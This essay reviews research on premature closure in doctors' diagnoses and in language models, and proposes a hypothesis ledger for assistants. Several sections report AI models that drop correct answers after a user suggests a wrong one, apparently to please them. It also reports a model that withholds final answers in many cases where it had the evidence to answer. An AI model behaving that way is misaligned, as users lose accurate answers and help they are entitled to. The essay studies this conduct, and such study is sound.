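All 100 cases were errors, so the study can't show how often doctors stop just as early and turn out to be right. The reviewers also knew that each diagnosis was wrong, which makes it easier to see faults in the reasoning. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, measured this effect by asking 37 physicians to look for biases in eight written cases. The physicians reported an average of 3.45 biases per case when the outcome implied an error, compared with 1.75 when it implied a correct diagnosis. They also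 hardly agreed on which biases were present, with agreement between 0.000 and 0.044 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Counts of premature closure therefore depend on reviewers' ability to recognise it, which seems to be poor.

Ignorance can also look like premature closure. A doctor who has never learned that a disease can cause a certain symptom will not consider it, and a reviewer reading the file may conclude that the doctor stopped too soon. Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, had better evidence of what people were thinking, because they tracked which test results 88 students opened in eight simulated cases and asked the students to explain each diagnosis. Of the 304 wrong diagnoses, they attributed 24% to poor diagnostic skills, such as misreading an X-ray, 16% to missing knowledge, and only 10% to premature closure. They suggest that Graber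 and colleagues may have mistaken some knowledge gaps for other causes of error.

Students know less than specialists, so the share for practising doctors could be quite different. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* also used doctors' own explanations, and it lists premature closure among the three most common causes. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, a review of Swiss hospital records, 52 of 347 patients had at least one diagnostic error. In 40 of those 52 cases, the reviewers found that the doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis. This is good evidence that the correct diagnosis is often missing from the list, but it doesn't show whether the doctors stopped too soon or didn't know enough to add it.

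### An experiment with a distracting finding

Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to observe premature closure directly by measuring reading time. Misleading information might lead people to settle on an answer and skim the rest of the case, which should speed up their reading, or to struggle between two diagnoses, which should slow it down.

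Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates each diagnosed 12 written cases. Each case had three versions. Two contained a *salient distracting finding*, a striking detail that pointed to the wrong disease, either at the beginning or at the end, and the third left it out. In one case, a man with cirrhosis of the liver had undergone surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier, which might suggest that the cancer had returned. Each student saw four cases of each kind and no case twice. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the computer recorded the time students spent on each.

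| Result | No distractor | Early distractor | Late distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy, from 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Rate of errors matching the distractor | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Seconds per word, whole case | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Seconds per word, history | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Seconds per word, physical examination | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Seconds per word, laboratory results | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

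Distractors reduced accuracy wherever they appeared, and the difference between early and late distractors could be due to chance. Only the early distractor reliably reduced total reading time, by about 11%. This fits the idea that students settled on the wrong disease and paid less attention to what followed. But the late distractor caused nearly as many matching errors, and skimming can't explain much of those errors, because the students had already read most of the case when they reached the distractor.

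Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that *confirmation bias* could produce the same pattern. Students might have kept reading but looked only for support for their first idea, which would also be quicker than weighing alternatives. The researchers also asked students to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, and told them that "the first impression is often correct", which may have contributed to the effect. The effect could be smaller when people have more time.

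Misleading information doesn't always make people decide faster. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, tested 62 Dutch residents (doctors training in a speciality). The residents first saw certain diseases and then diagnosed new cases, some of which resembled those diseases but had other causes. They spent an average of 79 seconds on the look-alike cases and 76 on the rest. Perhaps some residents noticed that their first idea didn't quite fit.

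In *The stories the data can tell*, the psychologist Geoff Norman (2026) questions whether the students in the Emirates were biased. He argues that the distractor was just another piece of clinical information. A history of prostate cancer makes a recurrence more probable, so a program that followed Bayes' rule perfectly would also move towards the wrong answer. Norman reports that an AI model of such a program confirmed this for the cirrhosis case.

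That is a fair objection to treating the drop in accuracy as proof of bad reasoning. But it doesn't show that the students changed their minds by the right amount, and Norman accepts that it can't explain a difference between early and late distractors. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence doesn't matter, because the same likelihoods are multiplied together either way.

### Two views about what to do

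One group of researchers recommends changing how doctors think through checklists, diagnostic time-outs (planned pauses before committing to a diagnosis), structured reflection and the question "what else could this be?" A review by Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016), *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, found consistent benefits from guided reflection and from *cognitive forcing* (rules that make doctors stop and check their reasoning).

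The other group, which includes Norman, Henk Schmidt and Sílvia Mamede, puts more weight on what doctors know. Norman sees little evidence that teaching people to recognise biases reduces errors. Al Essa and colleagues, who include Schmidt and Mamede, attribute premature closure to confidence in an early wrong idea. They say doctors resist misleading information when they know enough about the diseases involved, especially which findings distinguish diseases that look alike.

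The two sides overlap more than this suggests, because Mamede also helped develop the best-known form of structured reflection. In the version that *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes, the doctor reads a case, gives a first diagnosis, and lists the findings for it, the findings against it, and any findings that should be present but aren't. The doctor then does the same for each alternative. The procedure makes doctors search their knowledge of particular diseases, rather than telling them to beware of bias.

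### Trials of reflection and checklists

On average, such tools improve diagnostic accuracy slightly. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) combined 29 studies with 2,732 participants. Without the three studies that had trained people with the tool first, the improvement was 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, an average person using a tool would do better than about 58% of people without one.

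Some individual results are more encouraging. In a 2010 experiment, Mamede and others had residents diagnose cases that resembled ones they had recently seen, and the resemblance led second-year residents into errors. Structured reflection then improved the diagnoses of both first- and second-year residents. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* found that reflection made students more accurate at identifying skin lesions but hardly changed their confidence and did not improve their calibration.

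Reopening the question can also make answers worse. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, asked 186 students to diagnose four cases. One group gave only its first impression. Two other groups also wrote down alternatives, with the evidence for and against each, before choosing a final diagnosis. One of these groups had to list two alternatives and the other six, though students in the second group averaged only about three.

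The first-impression group was right 47% of the time. The final answers of the other two groups were right 42% and 41% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who reflected changed their diagnosis in 70 cases, going from wrong to right in 30 and from right to wrong in 40. The correct diagnosis was on their lists in about 70% of cases, but in roughly four out of ten of those cases they chose another.

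Kämmer and colleagues tested whether a ready-made list would do better. Ninety medical students in Berlin diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, and could order up to 30 tests for each. One group gave only a final diagnosis, and another also had to write down and rank alternatives. A third group wrote down and ranked alternatives with the help of a checklist of 17 possible causes. The checklist contained the correct diagnosis for only half of the cases, and the researchers told these students that it might be incomplete.

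| Result | No list | Own list | Checklist with the correct diagnosis | Checklist without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final diagnosis | 49% | 53% | 75% | 43% |
| Correct diagnosis on the student's own list | Not recorded | 69% | 89% | 66% |
| Average confidence, from 10 to 100 | 59 | 65 | 73 | 68 |
| Average time per case | 2 min 59 s | 3 min 28 s | 3 min 52 s | 4 min 20 s |

Asking students to list alternatives had no reliable effect on accuracy. A checklist with the right answer helped a lot, probably because it supplied knowledge that some students lacked or had failed to recall. The incomplete checklist may have slightly reduced accuracy, though the drop from 49% to 43% could be chance, and it reliably made students more confident. A long list can look complete when it isn't, and a warning apparently didn't prevent that. This is a good reason for an assistant to keep its catch-all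 hypothesis even when it has many named explanations.

Checklists may also help less in other settings. *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of trainees in oral and facial surgery, found no reliable benefit from differential diagnosis checklists or from doubling the time allowed.

### Teaching the findings that separate diseases

The best evidence for the knowledge view comes from *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020), a trial with 91 Brazilian medical residents. The residents did a two-hour exercise on diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. For each case, they compared possible diagnoses, marked which findings several diseases shared and which pointed to only one, and then checked their work against experts' answers. This is much like working across the rows of Heuer's matrix, except that the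 residents also learned what they had missed.

A week later, the researchers showed each resident a case of hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease, then tested them on new cases that looked similar but had other causes. Residents who had studied the relevant group of diseases scored 0.40 on the cases that resembled the one they had just seen, and the others scored 0.24. On the remaining cases, the two groups did about equally well.

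The residents with the lower score had done the same exercise, but with the other group of diseases. If the benefit came from a general habit of reflecting, they should have resisted the misleading case too, so it apparently came from knowledge of the particular diseases. Doctors might therefore need separate lessons for every group of look-alike diseases. The trial doesn't show how long the benefit lasts or whether it extends to real patients.

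The Dutch experiment also supports this. After the residents had diagnosed the cases, the researchers gave them up to two seconds to decide whether each of a series of findings belonged to a disease. On the four cases where the earlier diseases could mislead them, the half who were better at recognising distinguishing findings gave an average of 0.35 misleading diagnoses, compared with 0.97 for the other half. Both groups took about the same time, so the more knowledgeable doctors weren't simply more careful. But the researchers measured knowledge rather than assigning it at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

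### What a model needs besides a list

A list of explanations is useful only to someone who knows what would tell them apart, so telling an assistant to "consider alternatives" may produce longer lists without better answers. The assistant should also know what it would expect to see if each leading explanation were true and its closest rival false. In the checkout example, an overloaded database should also slow down searches and shopping baskets, while a fault at the payment provider should not affect them. If the assistant can't think of such a difference, it should look for one in a reliable source before adding more explanations.

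The students who reflected were at least as likely to abandon a correct diagnosis as to fix a wrong one. A sensible rule for an assistant reviewing a case would be to change its leading hypothesis only when it can point to a finding it missed or misjudged, though these trials didn't test that rule.

Language models may have different gaps in their knowledge from medical students, and they may fail to use facts they could state if asked directly. Training examples could address both problems by pairing cases that look alike but differ in one decisive detail, as the Brazilian exercise did. That exercise helped residents only with the diseases they had studied, so developers shouldn't assume that practice on medical cases will make a model better at finding software faults.

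## Measuring how early current models commit

Researchers can measure how early a language model commits by giving it the same information once in a single message and once spread over several, then comparing the answers. Models usually do worse when the information is spread out, and this was still true of most models tested in 2026. The same line of work has found models that wait so long they never answer, and models that answer early and then drop a correct answer when someone suggests a wrong one.

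### Splitting a task into pieces

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) splits tasks from standard tests into pieces. One task is a school maths problem about Josh, who buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises its value by 150%. In the split version, the user first asks only how much profit Josh made. The price, the repairs and the rise in value follow in separate messages, so a model that answers before the last message has to invent a figure.

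The researchers prepared 90 to 120 tasks of each of six types: writing code, querying databases, calling software functions, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. For most of these, another model played the user, revealing at most one piece per message and choosing the one that best fitted the assistant's last reply. Fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 attempted the tasks ten times in each format, which produced over 200,000 conversations.

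On average, models scored 39% lower when a task arrived in pieces over several messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest, fell from 97 to 44 out of 100 on database queries and from 90 to 64 on maths. When models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original score, so rewording the tasks wasn't the reason for the drop. The scoring even favoured the split version, since a model could answer after every message and got credit for its best attempt. Two models that reason at length before replying, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

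Laban and colleagues also separated lost ability from lost reliability. A model could average 60% because it lacks ability, always solving six tasks out of ten and never the other four, or because it lacks reliability, solving every task in only six attempts out of ten. They measured ability as the 90th percentile of a model's scores over ten attempts at the same task, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

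Splitting the tasks reduced the near-best score by only 16% on average but more than doubled the gap, to about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but whether they did depended heavily on chance. Removing most of the randomness in the models' word choice still left a gap of about 30 points, because a small early difference can change the rest of a conversation.

### Newer models

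*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for newer models on the same six types of task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 when tasks arrived in pieces, and xAI's Grok 4.5 lost 16.4. The older GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. Grok 4.5 had the best score on complete tasks but not the smallest loss.

Comparing these losses with the earlier ones could overstate the progress. Both studies tested GPT-4o, and its average loss was about 28 points in the first and 19 in the second, which scored only the final answer and used different settings. Within the second study, GPT-5.6 Luna's loss was a little under a third smaller than GPT-4o's.

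Other results from late 2026 are similar. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (October 2026) compares conversations in which users clarify, reject or revise a request with single messages that contain the same information. Leading models did worse in the conversations, and the loss could persist or grow in longer ones. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that having models look up documents before answering did not remove the problem. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance, though, so the loss isn't inevitable.

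*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 recent model configurations on Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. Some tasks required the model to hold back. In one, the user pressed for a plan to quarantine a drug batch, although none of the company's formal triggers for quarantine had occurred. Across all tasks, the best model, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. However, the researchers chose tasks partly for their difficulty and had no single-message version for comparison, so this figure doesn't show how much of the failure came from committing early.

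### When the first answer comes

Laban and colleagues grouped the maths and coding conversations by how far along they were when the model first attempted an answer. (In the other tasks, models nearly always tried immediately.) The table gives average scores out of 100.

| First attempt came in the | Average of 15 models | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 31 | 36 | 41 | 40 |
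| Second fifth | 41 | 41 | 46 | 43 |
| Third fifth | 52 | 56 | 54 | 54 |
| Fourth fifth | 60 | 66 | 65 | 66 |
| Last fifth | 64 | 90 | 64 | 50 |

Models that waited did about twice as well as those that answered at once, but waiting until the very end didn't help all of them. DeepSeek-R1 did worse when it answered in the last fifth of the conversation than in the fourth. The models also chose when to answer, so the early and late groups may have contained different tasks. And a conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly, which could make successful first attempts look later than they were.

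*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) instead controlled when the model saw the question. Its test, MINT, has 1,035 medical cases split into pieces such as the patient's history, the examination and the laboratory results. In one version, the model saw the question and the possible answers first and was told to wait until it had enough information. It could answer at any point and change its answer later. In the other, the same pieces arrived in the same order, but the question came last.

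First answers in the question-first version were about 20 percentage points less accurate, on average, than answers in the question-last version. Answers in the question-last version were only about 4 points less accurate than when the model received the whole case at once. In these cases, most of the loss in accuracy came from answering early, and little from spreading out the evidence. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of early and late answerers, because the researchers controlled when the question appeared.

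The models differed enormously in how long they waited. These are the results for cases with nine pieces:

| Model | Average piece at first answer | Gave no final answer | First answer correct | Correct with the whole case at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med42-70B | 1.0 | 0% | 41% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.1 | 1% | 68% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.7 | 2% | 80% | 96% |
| o4-mini | 4.1 | 2% | 82% | 96% |
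| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 22% | 90% | 97% |
| MedGemma-27B | 7.2 | 47% | 77% | 87% |

Med42-70B, a medical model, answered in 99.9% of cases when given only the question and the options, with no information about the patient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 3.7%. The paper's headline figure, that models give over 55% of their answers within the first two turns, seems to apply only to GPT-5-mini.

The two models that waited longest, MedGemma-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also had first answers that came closest to the accuracy they reached when given the whole case at once. But they left many cases unanswered even after seeing all the evidence, and the accuracy figures for first answers appear to leave those cases out. On the 600 cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 93% of the cases it answered but gave no final answer in 22%. It therefore diagnosed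 about 73% of all the cases correctly, compared with 94% for GPT-5-mini, which answered sooner. Judging these two models only by how long they waited would favor the less useful one. When the question came last, Sonnet left only 2% of cases unanswered, so the instruction to wait probably caused most of the missing answers.

GPT-5-mini also recovered well from its early guesses. On the same cases, its first answers were 77% correct and its final answers 95%, about as accurate as when it received all the information at once. An early guess does less harm if the model keeps revising it and nobody acts on it in the meantime. The answer options may have helped by keeping the alternatives in the model's context throughout, but a shop owner asking about checkout failures doesn't supply such a list.

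Striking evidence made GPT-5-mini answer sooner. It gave its first answer right after the laboratory results in 75% of cases when they were the second of ten pieces of evidence, but in 14% when they were the fifth. Early results did less damage for diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory tests than for other diseases, where they led to many more wrong answers. This resembles the experiment in the Emirates, where an early distracting finding drew medical students towards the wrong disease.

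### When the model decides what to ask

In MINT, the evidence keeps coming whatever the model does, but an assistant that can end the inquiry itself may never see the deciding fact. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) examines cases in which a model submitted a wrong diagnosis before it had enough evidence. When given the rest of the evidence they needed, the models ranked the right diagnosis first in 49% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model. In many cases, then, they evidently knew enough medicine but stopped too soon.

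A first guess can also affect what the model learns next. In *CLIMB* (2026), four models each played a doctor interviewing patients who had several conditions at once. After each question, a separate model call read the transcript and judged what the evidence supported, without seeing the doctor's hypotheses. By the judge's assessment, the condition behind the patient's opening complaint led an equally severe second condition by 8 points at the start and by 16 when the doctor stopped. Since the judge was neutral, the growing lead must have come from the questions the doctor chose. The size of the final lead is uncertain, with a 95% range of 2 to 29 points. The doctors typically stopped after 12 of the 20 questions allowed, and in 46% of interviews they had not yet uncovered the second condition.

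### Questions without a right answer

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (May 2026) tested whether five models would abstain when no answer was justified. They gave the models 990 multiple-choice medical questions, removed the correct option from half of them, and told the models to abstain if no option was appropriate. On those questions, the models still picked an option 55% to 81% of the time in MedQA and 53% to 82% in AfriMed-QA, a second set of medical questions.

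In these cases the catch-all hypothesis was true, but the models usually didn't choose it. The test is a weaker measure of how early models commit, because no more evidence was coming. Models may also have learned from other multiple-choice tests that one of the specific answers is always right.

The researchers also used 861 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors. When a question lacked important details, the models answered too readily in 73% to 96% of cases if it showed no sign of danger, but in only 5% to 36% if the situation seemed urgent. So the models could hold back when they recognised a danger, but they seldom did so just because information was missing.

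The figures for low-risk questions probably overstate how often models commit to one explanation, because the scoring also counts replies that give too much advice on too little information. In one example, a patient described recurring hand tremors with little context. Grok 3 listed possible causes in detail, gave some interim advice and recommended follow-up care. The scoring counted this as premature closure, even though the reply kept several explanations open. The reply may have been too long, and perhaps it should have begun with a question.

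Handler and colleagues then added a *safety prompt*, a standing instruction to abstain when uncertain, ask for missing context, refer urgent cases for care and refuse unsafe requests. The table shows how often each model answered inappropriately without and with this prompt. The last column covers 191 questions that doctors wrote to provoke unsafe answers.

| Model | MedQA, correct option removed | HealthBench | Provocative questions |
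|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

The prompt helped every model, but many errors remained. Grok 3 improved most on questions where the correct option was missing, but it became less accurate on questions that had one, where the other four models lost only about 1 percentage point. On HealthBench questions with enough detail to answer, the models asked for clarification or referred the patient elsewhere 3.5% of the time with or without the prompt, so the prompt didn't make them needlessly evasive there.

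Laban and colleagues found that a milder instruction helped much less. They told GPT-4o that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask for clarification. Its average score on four of the split tasks rose from 59 to 60.

### Giving way too easily

Many models that commit to an answer early don't keep it. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, gave 17 models a medical question with the correct answer and one wrong one. If the model chose correctly, they offered the remaining wrong answers one at a time, each time asking it to keep its answer or switch.

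GPT-5.2, which the researchers tested in January 2026, chose the correct answer and kept it to the end on 90% of the MedQA questions, about the same as when it saw all the options at once. GPT-4o's score fell from 86% to 80%, and that of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fell from 74% to 56%.

The models were worse at defending a decision to abstain. In another version, every suggested diagnosis was wrong and the right choice was "none of the above". GPT-5.2 held to that choice throughout on 70% of the MedQA questions but on only 49% of a set of difficult real cases. (The paper also reports how far abstention fell from its starting level, but those starting figures are identical to the ones for accuracy, so the size of the fall is unreliable.)

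A good assistant that has abstained should also accept the right answer when it is suggested. On the difficult cases, GPT-5.2 accepted 93% of correct suggestions and 20% of wrong ones, while GPT-4o accepted 94% and 53%.

Three Qwen 3 models accepted correct and wrong suggestions equally often, a little under half the time. Guo and colleagues call this *blind switching* and suspect that the models were trying to please the user. But the models may have been guessing. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and they kept a correct answer to the end in about 13% of the difficult cases, close to the 12.5% chance of three coin tosses all landing heads.

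In November 2026, the team behind MINT published a related test in *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They gave seven models all the evidence in the same 1,035 cases and asked for a diagnosis without supplying any options. They then told each model that someone else favoured a particular wrong diagnosis and asked it to reconsider. The advice came from either experienced clinicians or neighbours without medical training, and included no new facts about the patient.

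After the clinicians' advice, GPT-5-mini went from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in 11% of all cases, and Med42-70B did so in 33%. After the neighbours' advice, the figures were 1% and 2%. Some movement towards the clinicians is reasonable, since an experienced doctor's opinion is evidence. But the models had already seen everything in the case, and when Med42-70B switched to a wrong diagnosis, it chose the suggested one 96% of the time.

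Med42-70B, which answered nearly every MINT case before reading about the patient, both commits too early and abandons its answers too easily. Kruglanski and Webster distinguish the urge to settle from the urge to stay settled, and the model's behavior resembles the first but shows little of the second. Training it simply to defend its answers would be a mistake, because it would then defend its early guesses too.

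### Why models commit early

The best-tested explanation is that models rely too much on their own earlier text, even after new information has made it wrong. Laban and colleagues found that correct programs from split conversations were 27% longer than those from single messages, which suggests that the models kept unneeded code from earlier attempts. In another test, they ended each split conversation by telling the model that its earlier solutions were wrong and repeating all the pieces of the task in one message. GPT-4o then scored 77 on average, but 93 when it got the complete task in a fresh conversation. It had the same information both times, so something in the earlier conversation was still lowering its score.

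Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, removed models' earlier replies from split maths problems and recovered part of the lost accuracy. They also had another model check GPT-5.2's replies in 150 real conversations for carried-over mistakes, and it flagged 14.3% of the replies. In one conversation, a user asked for a different method of plotting data, and the new code wrongly kept a setting from the old method. For the 96 replies with the most common kinds of mistake, the researchers replaced the model's earlier text with unrelated text of the same length, and all 96 mistakes disappeared. This is unsurprising, because there was nothing left to carry over, but it shows that conversation length alone didn't cause the mistakes.

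Li and colleagues ran the largest test and found a much smaller effect. They replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" in 2,973 split conversations and had it write the final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, roughly a seventh of the average loss from splitting the tasks. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that required calling software functions but fell by 13 on coding, presumably because the deleted replies contained useful code. Among tasks that a model either passes or fails, the change turned 51% of the failures into passes and 15% of the passes into failures. Deleting all of a model's earlier text is therefore a poor remedy, because that text can do serious harm in one conversation and be essential in another.

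Another explanation is that developers train and test models mostly on questions that are complete from the start, so models get little practice at waiting for more information. The evidence for this is indirect. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to a task split across several messages as they would to the complete task, and the models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. This shows that practice can fix the problem, but doesn't establish that a lack of practice caused it.

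The small models improved through training alone, which also counts against a rival explanation. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the loss comes from ambiguity in the conversation itself, and that larger models or better training alone cannot remove it. Ambiguity explains why early answers are often wrong, since the model has to guess what the user hasn't said yet, but it is a less convincing explanation for errors after the last piece of information has arrived.

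Rewards in training may also encourage early answers. If people or a program score each reply separately, a complete answer can earn a reward at once, while the benefit of a good question appears only in a later reply. Guo and colleagues blame training on human ratings for how readily the models give way, partly because some of the largest models were among the worst at maintaining an abstention. But larger models differ from smaller ones in many other respects, and none of these studies varied the reward. A direct test would train one copy of a model with rewards for single replies and another with rewards for whole conversations, then compare when each first commits to an answer.

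## Keeping a list of hypotheses through a conversation

A *hypothesis ledger* is a written list of hypotheses with the evidence that changed each entry. It is a better basis for an assistant's next reply than the assistant's own earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that deleting those earlier replies removed useful work along with the bad guesses. With a ledger, the assistant can keep the facts and drop the argument for a diagnosis that is no longer the most likely.

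Researchers have tried several ways of having models keep a list of hypotheses without training them to do it. The most encouraging results come from systems where a program does the arithmetic or the structure specifies what the model should look for. Giving models a general set of analysts' techniques helped some models and harmed others.

### What goes into an entry

Each entry needs an explanation, a weight, the evidence for and against it, and an observation that would separate it from its closest rival. After the shop owner has mentioned that only the mobile app fails, the entry for the faulty release might look like this:

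| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Explanation | A recent update to the app contains a bug |
| Weight | 0.42 |
| Evidence for | Only the mobile app fails (message 2) |
| Evidence against | None so far |
| What would separate it from the payment provider | Whether customers on the previous version of the app see the same failures |

Each hypothesis should be specific enough that evidence could show it is wrong. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes a troubleshooting assistant that records the suspected component for each hypothesis and how that component fails. For a water pump that sometimes won't start, "the starting capacitor has degraded" is easier to check than "an electrical problem", which would fit almost anything the assistant found.

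*OntoAct* (2026) records each hypothesis with the readings the faulty system should give if the hypothesis is true. A program then marks the hypothesis as refuted if any reading contradicts these predictions, confirmed if they all match, and open otherwise. This works for sensor readings, but a shop owner's remarks usually only make an explanation more or less probable.

It is better to record each piece of evidence once, with its source, in a numbered log that the hypotheses refer to. Written lists tend to repeat shared evidence under every hypothesis, and *LAMB* (2026) points out that a list of limited length must then leave out either findings or hypotheses. *LAMB* instead stores each hypothesis as an internal signal that takes up one token, but nobody can read or correct such a list. A numbered log saves much of the same space and stays readable.

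### Changing the ledger

The assistant needs six operations:

- **Add** an explanation when something suggests one that isn't on the list. Marozzo and Liò's assistant must quote the answer that supports the new entry. A program checks the quotation, rejects duplicates and accepts at most one new hypothesis at a time.
- **Merge** entries that turn out to be the same explanation in different words, and add their weights.
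- **Split** an entry that has become too broad. If the payment provider's 0.28 becomes "an outage" and "an expired certificate", the two parts must still total 0.28. The British analysts' probabilities grew when they divided a possibility into parts, so a program should check this.
- **Demote** an entry when the evidence turns against it. The assistant stops spending questions on it but keeps it in the record, with a weight above zero.
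- **Revive** a demoted entry when new evidence favours it.
- **Keep the catch-all**, however long the list gets. Marozzo and Liò include an "other cause" entry but don't allow it as the final diagnosis.

### Four messages about the checkout

Suppose the assistant asks about older versions of the app. The owner replies that they fail too, and adds that the failures always happen in the evening. In a fourth message, the owner mentions that the app's own server makes a backup every night at eight. The table shows the weights after each message.

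| Explanation | 1. Checkout sometimes fails | 2. Only the mobile app | 3. Older versions too, always in the evening | 4. Backup at eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database contention | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Payment provider | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Faulty release | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Nightly backup | not listed | not listed | not listed | 0.25 |
| Something else | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

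The assistant gives the failures on older versions a likelihood of 0.9 under the database and payment provider hypotheses, 0.1 under the release and 0.5 under the catch-all. The release drops from first place to third, and the database regains weight. Shops are busy in the evening, so the assistant gives the timing a likelihood of 0.3 under every hypothesis. This leaves the weights unchanged, but the assistant still logs the timing.

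That fact matters in the fourth message, when the assistant adds the backup as a new entry and estimates that it should have had 0.02 of the catch-all's original 0.05. The assistant goes back through the log and estimates how probable each fact would be if the backup were the cause. It chooses 0.7 for the failures in the app alone, 0.9 for the failures on older versions and 0.9 for the timing. Multiplying 0.02 by these probabilities and rescaling the whole list gives the backup a weight of 0.25. If the assistant had instead given the backup two fifths of the catch-all's current weight, the result would have been only 0.03, because the evidence about the evenings would never have counted in the backup's favour.

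The log also guards against counting a fact twice. If the owner later repeats that the failures happen only in the evening, and the assistant treats this as new evidence, the backup's weight doubles to 0.50 and the backup becomes the leading hypothesis, even though the repetition added no information.

### When the evidence does not separate the entries

A ledger makes it easy to see that the assistant knows much more about the fault but still can't tell whether the payment provider or the database caused it. The payment provider has been 1.2 times as probable as the database since the second message, because both later messages were equally probable under the two explanations.

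*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example. GroundWork is a program in which a person and a language model build arguments from a set of documents. It can compare rival claims in a matrix modelled on ACH, with the evidence that best distinguishes them at the top. In one scenario, an analyst asks whether the United States can close its supply gap in rare-earth magnets within five years. Five public reports contain much relevant evidence, including low domestic production, reliance on China and opportunities to build new factories. The matrix shows that most of this evidence describes the present situation, which is the same whether or not the gap closes in time. The analyst therefore leaves the question open and records, as a sign to watch, how quickly new processing and magnet plants would have to grow.

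In another scenario, a lawyer temporarily sets aside an inspector general's report and finds that half of the evidence for the opposing side's claim depended on it. An assistant could check its leading hypothesis the same way, by setting aside all the evidence that came from one person.

Vink and colleagues wrote these scenarios to show what the program can do. They also interviewed four experts about it, but they didn't measure whether people who use it reach better conclusions.

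### Where to keep the ledger

A list of hypotheses can be kept in the visible reply, in the model's reasoning, in a note that the system adds to the model's input at every turn, or in a separate program.

| Place | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reply | Longer replies, which the user has to read | Old versions of the list remain in the conversation next to the new one |
| Model's reasoning | Extra computation and delay at each turn | The list disappears between turns, or the model writes it without using it |
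| Note added at each turn | Space in the input, and a step to update the note | Outdated entries and wrong inferences survive as if they were facts |
| Separate program | More model calls, and software to build and maintain | The arithmetic is exact but the likelihoods are wrong |

The simplest way for a model to keep its list of hypotheses is to write it in the reply. Keeping the list in the reasoning spares the user from reading it, but many systems discard the reasoning once the model has replied. The model then has to rebuild the list from the conversation each time, and may leave out a hypothesis it had moved down the list.

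A note avoids this problem and can stay short. *DQA* (2026) describes an assistant for company IT support that looks up similar past cases and groups them by underlying cause. The assistant carries forward only the accumulated evidence and the relative support for each cause, so its input doesn't have to grow with the conversation. In tests of agents on long tasks, *Beyond Memory* (2026) found that a written account of the current situation particularly helped agents track changes and tell rival diagnoses apart.

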